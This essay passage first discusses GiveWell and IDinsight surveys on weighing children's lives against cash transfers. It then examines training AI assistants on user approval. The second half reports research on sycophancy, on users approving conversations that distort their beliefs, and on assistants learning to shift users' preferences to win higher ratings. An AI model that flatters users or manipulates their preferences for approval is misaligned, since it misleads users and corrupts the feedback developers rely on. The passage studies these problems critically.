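The result is a moral weight of 143, although no parent said that a child was worth $40,800 or 143 years of doubled consumption. The calculation assumes that people would pay in proportion to the size of the risk reduction, and they wouldn't. People first asked about a reduction of 10 in 1,000 offered only about one and a half times as much as people first asked about 5 in 1,000. In an earlier pilot with 94 people, a reduction 30 times as large only roughly doubled the offers. Someone who answered this way might pay $100 to avoid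 a risk of 1 in 1,000 and $200 to avoid a risk of 30 in 1,000. The value per death is then either $100,000 or less than $7,000, depending on which question the interviewer asks. IDinsight chose 5 in 1,000 to match other studies, which helps in comparing results but doesn't show that the resulting value is correct.

Some of this comes from trouble with fractions. At the first attempt, only 34% of respondents recognised that 1 in 100 is a larger risk than 2 in 1,000, though nearly everyone got it right after one or two explanations. In some German experiments with better-educated people, up to half compared risk reductions incorrectly. IDinsight's main estimate left out the roughly 38% of its respondents who failed a set of easier tests. A few respondents also seem to have named the usual price of medicine instead of what the protection was worth to them. In IDinsight's *Save a life or receive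 cash?* (2019), one respondent says that children's medicines are always cheaper than adults', so they wouldn't pay more for a child.

### Six children or five

The second method avoids questions about small risks by asking people to decide for their community. Programme A saves six children under five and gives $1,000 to each of five poor families. Programme B saves only five children but gives $1,000 each to a larger number of families. If a woman chooses A when B would help 25 families, but chooses B when it would help 35, she values saving one more child's life at between 20 and 30 cash transfers, or $20,000 to $30,000.

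As interviewers raised the number of transfers, 54% of respondents switched from saving the extra child to giving the cash, about half of them at $30,000 or less. Another 8% chose the cash every time. The remaining 38% never switched, even when the alternative was 10,000 transfers worth $10 million. IDinsight used all these answers to estimate a value of $91,049 for a child under five.

The refusals make this figure very uncertain. The estimate was $200,877 in Ghana, where 52% never switched, and $14,499 in Kenya, where 24% never switched. The standard errors are several times larger than the estimates, so the difference doesn't show that Ghanaians value children's lives more than Kenyans do.

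Respondents consistently gave priority to young children. They valued a child under five 1.2 times as highly as an older person when paying to reduce a risk, and 1.9 times as highly when choosing for the community. In separate questions about saving people of different ages, the estimated value of people over 40 was negative. Redfern and colleagues sensibly don't take this literally. Their statistical model assumes that each additional life adds a fixed amount to a programme's appeal, and it doesn't work when many people choose the younger group however many older people the alternative would save.

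They add that nobody they interviewed argued against older people's lives. But Attah (not his real name), a 52-year-old farmer in Ghana who appears in IDinsight's *Beneficiary Profiles* (2019), comes fairly close. He would save a sick child rather than give money to the child's family, but would choose the money if the sick person were elderly, because old people "take more than they provide".

The survey implied much higher weights than the staff had chosen:

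| Source of the weights | Death averted, under five | Death averted, five or older |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell staff, August 2019 | 48 | 85 |
| Survey, paying to reduce a risk | 143 | 118 |
| Survey, choosing between programmes | 318 | 167 |
| GiveWell, November 2019 | 100 | 100 |

GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) attributes the direction of the change to the survey and separate arguments for putting more weight on health. It explains that GiveWell chose round numbers to signal uncertainty, and treated all deaths equally because many people would find that reasonable.

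IDinsight later wrote that the survey had pushed GiveWell to give more to health charities, but GiveWell said that the new weights made no major difference to how it allocated money in 2019. The $10,000 example suggests that this is because the malaria programme was already far ahead. At the old weight of 48, saving two children counts for 96, and doubling the consumption of 15 people counts for 15. Cash would be the better choice only if a child's life had a weight below 7.5. (The 15 leaves out benefits to recipients' neighbours, which GiveWell now considers significant.) The weights matter more for income programmes that nearly meet GiveWell's bar for funding, and GiveWell says that doubling the value it places on consumption would bring some of them above it.

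### The same refusals six years later

In January 2025 GiveWell gave IDinsight $299,083, mostly to pilot better ways of asking the question. GiveWell's *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)* explains that the refusals were a large part of the problem, because taking them at face value would greatly inflate the weight on preventing deaths. The plan was to start with small groups and then question about 100 people each in Kenya and India.

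IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* describes how interviewers asked people to explain the question back and say how certain they were of their answers. The interviewers gave people time to think and used scripts meant to reduce hypothetical bias. IDinsight also tried the "Bayesian truth serum", which rewards answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted, and a method that asks people what others would choose.

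None of this made the answers more consistent than in 2019. About a quarter of respondents in Kenya said they would choose saving one more child over any number of cash transfers, almost the same share as six years earlier. The repeated result makes it unlikely that people refuse the trade only because they are hurried or careless. But it doesn't show why they refuse, since a question that provokes a reaction once will probably provoke it again.

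The pilots also compared cash with less anaemia in children, and with access to contraception for a young woman who wasn't yet pregnant. Many people refused to trade the reduction in anaemia for any number of cash transfers, and nearly everyone refused to trade access to contraception. The sanctity of life doesn't easily explain this, because these choices didn't involve saving anybody from imminent death. Perhaps people think access to contraception is a right that money can't replace. Or perhaps they dislike any choice in which one person loses health care so that others can have cash, whatever the amounts.

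IDinsight recommends going back to the 2019 method of asking people what they would pay to reduce a risk. This produces fewer refusals, partly because people can't offer more money than they have. A mother who thinks her child's life is beyond price still has to name a sum she could afford, so the method may hide her refusal without resolving it.

### Why someone might refuse $10 million

Confusion probably explains only some of the refusals. In the 2019 choices between lives and cash, 88% of people passed both checks, recognising a plainly better programme and repeating an earlier choice. Even people who understood the question may not have taken the highest offers seriously, since most lived in villages and few villages have anything like 10,000 families. Some may also have been uncomfortable telling a stranger that they would let a child die for money.

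Redfern and colleagues found that some people never switched to cash because they doubted that the money would reach families or be of much use to them. Patience, a 49-year-old Ghanaian woman in IDinsight's interviews, thought that families would waste it on alcohol and food, and that she would too. She preferred fertiliser because she could use it only on the farm. A person who refuses for this reason puts a low value on the transfers, so her refusal is little evidence of how much she values a life. Researchers can also check her belief about how people spend cash.

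Others gave moral reasons, saying that life is sacred and that nobody should compare it with money. Like the people who offered money for penguins, they were judging what ought to happen, and someone can hold this view while accepting that the cash would make thousands of families much better off. But the principle is hard to apply, because if 10,000 poor families each received $1,000, some of them would very probably pay for treatment that saved a child's life. A person who cared only about saving lives would therefore have a good reason to choose the cash.

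The last possibility is that refusers had an extremely strong preference but might have switched at a higher number, such as 50,000 transfers. In 2019 the offers stopped at 10,000, so nobody could tell. In 2025 people said that *no* number would be enough, which rules this out if they meant it literally. GiveWell doubts that they did, or at least that a country could be run that way. A government that put no limit on the value of a life could not build a road while the same money might save one more child.

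One person can also give answers that seem to conflict. Ali, a 48-year-old night guard in Kenya, would spend $10,000 on cash transfers rather than mosquito nets, because "poverty is a disease that is worse than malaria". He also doubted that nets would prevent many deaths, since people choose whether to sleep under them. But when the interviewer described a very sick child in a poor family, he chose to save the child. His own daughter had died the year before, aged 12. He may have put more value on a child he could picture than on children who might one day catch malaria, or he may have believed that the treatment would work and the nets wouldn't. Asking him only one of the questions would have given a misleading idea of what he thought.

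### Dropping them, capping them or counting them

How much the refusals matter depends on how researchers count them. Take 100 people who divide in the same way as IDinsight's respondents: 8 always choose cash, 54 switch and 38 never do. Suppose that the first 8 value an extra child saved at nothing, that half of the switchers value it at $15,000, and that the other half value it at $60,000. (IDinsight's real respondents were more spread out.)

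| Treatment of the 38 refusers | Average value | Moral weight from the average | Median value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | $32,700 | 114 | $15,000 |
| Capped at $100,000 | $58,250 | 204 | $60,000 |
| Capped at $10 million | $3.8 million | about 13,400 | $60,000 |
| Counted in full, with no limit | No finite average | No finite weight | $60,000 |

With a cap of $10 million, the other 62 people's answers hardly affect the average. Without a cap, a single refuser would make the average infinite, whatever the others answered.

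IDinsight's estimate of $91,049 is also capped in a sense, though less obviously. The statistical model used only each person's first three choices, which offered at most 105 transfers, so someone who would refuse any sum looks the same in the data as someone who would have switched at $200,000.

Dropping people makes sense if they misunderstood the question or thought the cash would vanish. Dropping people for a moral view is harder to justify, because it excludes them for caring so much about saving lives. The median seems a better way to include them. It counts each refuser as one person who wants more weight on saving lives, whether she would refuse $100,000 or every sum. As in the oil-spill survey, though, the median doesn't measure the total gain in welfare.

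Follow-up questions would help more than any formula. Interviewers could offer people who refused the cash something else, such as school fees or Patience's fertiliser. Those who then switched had probably objected to the cash. Interviewers could tell the rest that the larger programme would save two children over the following years because families could afford treatment. Anyone who then accepted would be weighing lives against lives, and would have no objection to cash itself.

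### A helmet or the money

People's behaviour suggests a much lower value. Killeen (2025), in *A New Experimental Method for Estimating Demand for Non-market Goods*, offered motorcycle-taxi passengers in Nairobi a choice between a free helmet and cash. Some passengers, chosen at random, first received estimates of the risk of dying on a motorcycle and of how well helmets prevent deaths. Killeen measured how much more passengers wanted a helmet when they thought it more likely to save their lives. The results implied that a statistical life was worth $224 after adjusting for Kenyan prices, or about 5% of a year's income. Redfern and colleagues' main estimate for adults, similarly adjusted, is about $78,600, or 350 times as much.

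If GiveWell converted Killeen's figure in the way IDinsight converted its own, preventing an adult's death would have a weight of about 0.05, and cash would easily outrank any malaria programme. Killeen doesn't recommend this. The figure applies to small changes in a person's own risk, and Killeen warns against using it to value treatments that greatly reduce the chance of death. It also doesn't measure what parents would give up for their children. A low figure partly reflects how badly people need the money, so someone who takes the cash to buy food may value her life as much as anyone does. Still, Killeen concludes that aid might do more good if more of it went towards consumption.

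GiveWell is wary of evidence from behaviour because people may be wrong about how well a product works. Killeen's method partly addresses this by using each passenger's own estimate of the risk. But the gap between the survey and behavioural estimates is far too large to be explained by the modest exaggeration that researchers usually find in surveys, so at least one of the two methods must be measuring something other than how people weigh their lives against income.

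IDinsight's own survey contains other evidence in favour of income. Respondents rated their lives 2.8 out of 10 on average. Those with twice the consumption rated theirs 0.4 points higher, while those with a health condition rated theirs 0.3 points lower. IDinsight says that these results, taken alone, suggest income matters more to people's well-being than their stated preferences imply. However, comparing living people's ratings leaves out what a child loses by dying.

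### Whose values decide

IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power* argues that somebody's values will decide how aid money is spent, and that they should be the values of the people who have to live with the result. The argument is strong even if recipients' answers are poor evidence of welfare, because it concerns who is entitled to a say. IDinsight also suggests that GiveWell may be among the most democratic private foundations in the world.

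Private foundations aren't democratic. GiveWell decided what to ask and how much the answers would count, and respondents couldn't vote it out. In 2020, when it wanted separate weights for each age, it based 60% of the result on a survey of about 70 of its largest donors, most of them men. IDinsight's survey in Africa counted only indirectly, through a standard measure of years of life lost that GiveWell thought broadly similar to the survey's results. GiveWell had practical reasons for this, since IDinsight hadn't asked about newborns and its detailed results put seven- and eight-year-olds far above six- and nine-year-olds, probably because the samples were small. GiveWell also wrote that it didn't really trust the survey to describe people's preferences coherently and accurately. But it kept the ratio between lives and income that the survey had helped to set, and that ratio affects far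 more money than the exact weight for a six-year-old.

The respondents were also mostly deciding about other people. A survey can show that most adults in a district would rather save a neighbour's child than give cash to 30 families, but those families might disagree, and a child under five is too young to survey.

GiveWell (2025) now weights preventing a death by the person's age. The weight rises from 84 for a newborn to 134 at ages five to nine, then falls to 86 at forty and 12 after eighty. GiveWell calls this approach unsatisfactory because it grew out of a series of ad hoc projects and has no clear rationale. It plans to collect more preferences with the methods IDinsight recommended, and to look at people's real-life choices. Before the pilots, though, GiveWell put only a 15% chance on a new full survey changing the weight for young children by more than half.

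GiveWell has responded to its unresolved doubts by lowering its bar for programmes that raise incomes, a change it announced in a podcast recorded in June 2025. Such a programme can now qualify if a donor who values extra income twice as highly as GiveWell does would consider it about as good as GiveWell's usual health grants.

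## User approval as a training signal for AI assistants

GiveWell paid for interviews with about 2,000 people and then spent years deciding how much weight to give their answers. Companies that build AI assistants collect far more preferences, much less formally. A user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a chat, or a paid rater picks the better of two replies to the same question. The companies can then use these judgements to train the next version of the assistant, so a judgement made in a second may affect how the assistant treats everybody.

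### From a click to a change in behaviour

Nobody can rate every reply an assistant might write. Developers therefore train a preference model, which learns from human ratings or choices to predict which reply people will favour. It gives each reply a score, and the difference between two scores determines how likely people are to choose one over the other:

probability of choosing A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(B's score − A's score))

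This is the formula from the kidney study in another form (e is about 2.718). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 1 point gives 73%. Training adjusts the scores to fit raters' choices as well as possible, so if raters prefer a flattering reply to a blunt one 73 times out of 100, the flattering reply ends up 1 point ahead.

The assistant then writes many replies, the preference model scores them, and further training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. An assistant trained only to maximise the score would flatter everyone, even though 27 raters in 100 preferred the blunt reply.

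The score also doesn't show why people preferred a reply. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) points out that current methods can't separate what people want from their moods, biases and mistaken beliefs. The score therefore also reflects any weakness for flattery. This is one source of sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to affirm the user's views whether or not this is warranted.

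Developers once relied on approval alone, but they now also train assistants on text that AI systems generate from written principles, which companies call specifications or constitutions. Human feedback still plays a central role, according to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which also examines what kinds of conversation users approve of.

### Approval in conversations that might mislead

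Sharma and colleagues used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, during one week in December 2025. They were looking for "disempowerment potential", meaning a risk that a conversation would leave someone with false beliefs or lead them away from their own values. They distinguished three kinds:

- Reality distortion, as when the assistant confirms a user's belief that the government is following him.
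- Value judgement distortion, as when a user lets the assistant decide whether her boyfriend is a bad person.
- Action distortion, as when a user asks for every message in a courtship and sends them word for word.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that would still be 76,000 cases daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (under 1%). In conversations that could distort a user's view of reality, the assistant seldom made things up and more often agreed too readily with what the user already believed.

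In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a larger share of thumbs-ups than the average conversation. This was true for all three kinds of distortion.

However, approval was well below average when users seemed to have adopted the assistant's value judgements or acted on its words. Some users had sent a message the assistant wrote and come back to say things like "it wasn't me". But when users had adopted false beliefs, approval was above average, and most of them kept those beliefs.

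Part of this contrast comes from the method. The researchers could usually recognise a distorted action only because the user expressed regret in the same conversation, and a user who has just expressed regret is unlikely to click thumbs-up. A user who sent the message, lost a friend and never returned to the chat would not be counted as regretful. The contrast still makes sense, because people can mark down advice that they can see has hurt them, but a man who now believes that his colleagues are spying on him will be grateful to the assistant that "confirmed" it. His approval fails Hausman's first condition, that the person has true beliefs.

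Sharma and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their study. They saw single conversations, not what people did afterwards. Users rated whole conversations, so the data don't show how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. People who bother to rate may differ from those who don't, and other companies' assistants may behave differently. The classifiers also made mistakes. More than 95% of their ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but a one-level error could turn "mild", which didn't count, into "moderate", which did.

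Some of the approval may also have an innocent explanation. A user who asks whether to send a message and gets a clear answer has received what she asked for, and the answer may have been good. The researchers acknowledge that their results could reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others.

They also tested whether a preference model reproduces users' preferences. Claude wrote 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts, and a standard preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, ranked them. If the model had strongly rewarded disempowering replies, they would have become more common among the top-ranked replies as the number to choose from grew. Their share hardly changed, so this model neither worsened the problem, as training on raw thumbs-ups might have, nor reduced it.

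### The assistant people choose

Experiments can show more directly what people like and how it affects them. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies. In one, 500 Americans discussed a personal problem with three unlabelled assistants. All three ran on GPT-4o, but one had instructions to agree with the user, one to stay neutral and one to challenge the user. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% of participants chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance.

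People who chose this assistant tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Their choices were honest and reasonably well informed about how the conversation felt, but they did not measure the quality of the advice, so a developer who trained on them as a general measure of quality would be misreading them.

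Another of the studies randomly assigned 1,364 people to one of the three assistants or to none. Those with an assistant were to have 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, often about something unwise, such as neglecting sleep. People with the sycophantic assistant rated their satisfaction with real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral one.

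The difference is small, and the measure was not one of the study's main outcomes. The difference is also between two assistants, so it doesn't show that using the sycophantic one was worse than using none. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people, and the researchers found no difference in emotional well-being.

Ibrahim and colleagues think that the assistant raised the standard by which people judged their friends. People in the neutral group felt more understood by other humans than by the assistant by 0.56 points, compared with 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. If that explanation is right, some of the drop in satisfaction is scale recalibration, as with the Tongan migrants whose position improved but who didn't rate it any higher. Even if the friends were as kind as before, finding them disappointing is a loss, and over a longer period people might start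 to neglect them.

Throughout the three weeks, people with the sycophantic assistant found their conversations more helpful and felt better afterward than people with the other two assistants. A company that looked only at ratings after each conversation would have concluded that the sycophantic assistant was a better product.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared approval with accuracy. They gave one OpenAI model different instructions and had a simulated user repeatedly press it to accept wrong answers. An "objective" version, told to judge claims on their merits, ended up with the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version without special instructions and 8.7% for a version told to put agreement first. Without that pressure, all the versions were about equally accurate on a general knowledge test.

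In a separate experiment, 200 people discussed policies such as a four-day working week with one of the versions. They rated the objective version lowest for respect (3.66 out of 5, against 4.47 for the most sycophantic) and satisfaction. They also trusted it less than the version without special instructions.

The ratings came from discussions of policies on which reasonable people disagree, and the accuracy figures came from factual questions that the participants never saw, so these results don't show that people prefer wrong answers. Naveed and Fain also couldn't separate the effect of disagreement from that of tone, and people might have liked an equally independent assistant that was more polite. Making the assistant more sycophantic than it already was brought no significant gain in approval, so a company might not lose much by stopping short of outright flattery.

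Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other quality they wanted from AI. That is also a stated preference, and it conflicts with the ratings. The survey answers have the advantage that people gave them when nobody was flattering them. But it is easy to favour truthfulness before hearing an unwelcome truth, such as that your business plan is bad.

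### When the assistant can change the score

So far, the user's preferences have been treated as fixed, with ratings measuring them more or less well. Carroll and colleagues ask what happens if an AI can change the preferences people use to rate it. In their example, Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to help her eat well, even if she later asks for fast food. The assistant can encourage her to eat well, or it can soothe her worries about her health until she no longer minds.

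Suppose an assistant either encourages or soothes a user in the first week, then orders her either healthy meals or fast food in the second. In this invented example, encouragement is worth 5 by her original preferences, soothing 3, healthy meals 5 and fast food 1. Once soothed, she would rate soothing 8 and fast food 9.

| Whose preferences set the score | Encourage, then healthy meals | Soothe, then fast food |
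|---|---|---|
| Alice's at the start | 5 + 5 = 10 | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| Alice's at each step | 5 + 5 = 10 | 3 + 9 = 12 |
| Alice's at the end, looking back | 5 + 5 = 10 | 8 + 9 = 17 |

Training an assistant to maximise a user's satisfaction at each step will lead it to soothe her, and training it to maximise her final verdict will push it even more strongly in that direction. This can happen without the assistant planning to manipulate anyone, because training strengthens whatever behaviour led to high scores. As with Paul, the artist who might become a banker, the scores favour whichever preferences are easiest to satisfy.

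Carroll and colleagues think standard training on human feedback resembles the last row, because raters judge a reply after reading it. A reply that flatters them or hides something has already influenced them by the time they score it. The resemblance is loose, since one reply rarely changes what a rater wants from life, but a user who talks to the same assistant every day is closer to Alice's position.

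One might hope to fix this by choosing the right preferences to score by. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of defining what an AI should aim for:

| What the AI should aim for | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The best score by the person's preferences at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| The best score by their preferences at the end | Ignores what they wanted before the AI influenced them |
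| The best score by their preferences at the start | Can hold them to wishes they would have outgrown |
| The best score by the preferences they would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping them to improve those preferences, and can still reward unwanted influence |
| The best score at each moment, without changing how their preferences develop | Often leaves nothing the AI may do |
| The best immediate score, ignoring the future | Still rewards influence that pays at once, such as clickbait |
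| The best score by one "correct" set of preferences | Somebody has to choose the set |
| Only what every set of preferences they might come to have rates at least as good as inaction | Often leaves nothing the AI may do |

"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" concludes that each definition of alignment it considers either leads to unwanted influence in some cases or is too cautious to be practical. Even holding to someone's original preferences doesn't prevent influence. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will hate the life once he has it. An AI that serves his original ambition will push him to become a poet and keep him in that life even though he is miserable.

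Another pair of examples shows why no formula could settle the matter. Bob doesn't want an AI to show him conspiracy theories, but if it did, he would come to believe them and want more. Diana is tired and doesn't want an AI trainer to nudge her off the couch, but once she is exercising, she is glad of the nudges. Most people would want the AI not to show Bob the theories, and many would want it to nudge Diana. Yet Carroll and colleagues give both cases exactly the same numbers, so any rule based only on those numbers must treat Bob and Diana alike.

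These are toy examples with made-up preferences. They prove that each definition can fail, but not that it would fail often in a real product. The AI in these examples also knows everyone's preferences perfectly, which makes the result more worrying, because better measurement alone wouldn't solve the problem.

### Asking later

The simplest remedy is to ask users for their ratings later. A user who thought a message to her ex-boyfriend was perfect on Monday may regret it by Friday. Sharma and colleagues recommend research on training that takes long-term outcomes into account, and such training should catch harms like regretted messages.

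A delay would help less with the man who thinks his colleagues are spying on him, because by Friday he may be even more certain of it. It can even increase the reward for influence. In Bob's case, leaving him alone scores 10 at each step. Showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 at first, while he still objects, and 100 at each later step. Over two steps, leaving him alone scores higher, 20 to 0, but over three, converting him does, 100 to 30. A longer view does discourage clickbait, because people click today and lose trust in the site later. Whether a delay helps therefore depends on whether the person sees the harm before the influence has changed how they judge it.

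A second proposal is to count only ratings that people give after reflection. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) would require that when people look back over the whole period, they don't seriously regret how things went. If this were the only requirement, the assistant would pass in Alice's case, because the last row of her table shows her looking back contentedly on her fast food.

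Asking raters to reflect would be a better test if they received information the assistant hadn't supplied. A developer could show them a reply that contradicts their view, with the evidence for each side, and ask which reply they now prefer. This takes minutes rather than the second needed for a thumbs-up, so developers could do it only for a sample of conversations. They would also have to check whether the people who agreed to take part differed from other users.

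### Standards and limits

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that AI systems should be aligned with standards suited to their social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, rather than with preferences. They also propose that everyone with a stake should negotiate those standards.

Medicine already works somewhat like this. A good doctor doesn't prescribe antibiotics for a cold, even if the patient would be pleased, because professional standards forbid it. Such standards can protect users whose judgement an assistant has already distorted, which ratings can't do. But doctors have a fairly well-defined job, while the same assistant may act as an editor, a tutor and a confidant in one afternoon, and a tutor should correct mistakes that a confidant might let pass. Companies' written principles are a step towards standards for assistants,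 but a company that writes its own hasn't negotiated them with anybody.

Kanwal and Tran would also limit how much an assistant may change people's preferences, regardless of what the new preferences are. They compare the preferences a person is expected to have with the assistant to those the person would have had under some baseline, such as very little intervention. They then cap both the gap at any one time and the total of the gaps over time. Suppose Alice would have kept rating the importance of her health at 7 out of 10, but with the assistant her rating falls to 6, 5 and then 4 over three weeks. The gaps are 1, 2 and 3, which add up to 6. A cap of 2 on any one gap, or of 5 on the total, would rule out the fall to 4.

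The same limits would stop an assistant from helping a heavy smoker care more about his health, because they depend only on the size of a change. Kanwal and Tran recognise that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable for cases such as addiction, and that anyone's choice of baseline and limits reflects their own values. Changes are also hard to measure, because nobody can observe what Alice would have wanted without the assistant, though a company could estimate average effects by giving different versions to randomly chosen users.

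A more promising proposed rule for beliefs is that an assistant's behavior should not be expected to increase factual errors that affect what people want. This rule would apply directly to the case of the imagined spies, where both ratings and reflection fail. It also requires less agreement about how people should live, although somebody still has to decide what counts as an error.

### Whose judgement replaces the user's

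All these remedies face the objection that a company which overrides its users' approval puts its own judgement in place of theirs. In the study of Claude, Anthropic's own model classified conversations as potentially disempowering, using definitions the researchers wrote. Many of the people in those conversations had given them a thumbs-up. A company may also have commercial or political reasons for deciding that users don't know what is good for them.

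Some users say they need what critics call sycophancy. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected about 3,600 Reddit posts and 140,000 comments. They found that people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often deliberately sought affirming replies as emotional support, and they argue that eliminating such replies altogether may be a mistake. Other users in the same discussions compared their reliance on the chatbot's validation to an addiction. Reddit posts can't show which experience is more common, but a lonely person who wants kind words after a bad day isn't making an obvious mistake.

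The objection is strongest for questions about values. If a woman asks whether she should forgive her sister, an assistant that lectures her is no better than one that flatters her. Sharma and colleagues agree, and warn that even a well-meaning AI can disempower people by substituting its values for theirs. They would rather it helped her work out what she thinks. The objection is much weaker for factual questions, because an assistant that declines to confirm a nonexistent plot doesn't take a decision away from anyone.

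Training on user approval also relies on the developer's judgement. The developer decides whom to ask, when to ask them and how much their answers count. Asking users in the first minute after a conversation, rather than during the following month, is as much a judgement about what matters as any written principle.

Training on a user's choice is also different from respecting it, because a thumbs-up can change the assistant that other people get, whereas a patient who refuses a transfusion decides only for herself. A company could have its assistant encourage a user who asks for encouragement, without letting her approval make the assistant more agreeable to a man who wants to know whether his colleagues are spying on him.
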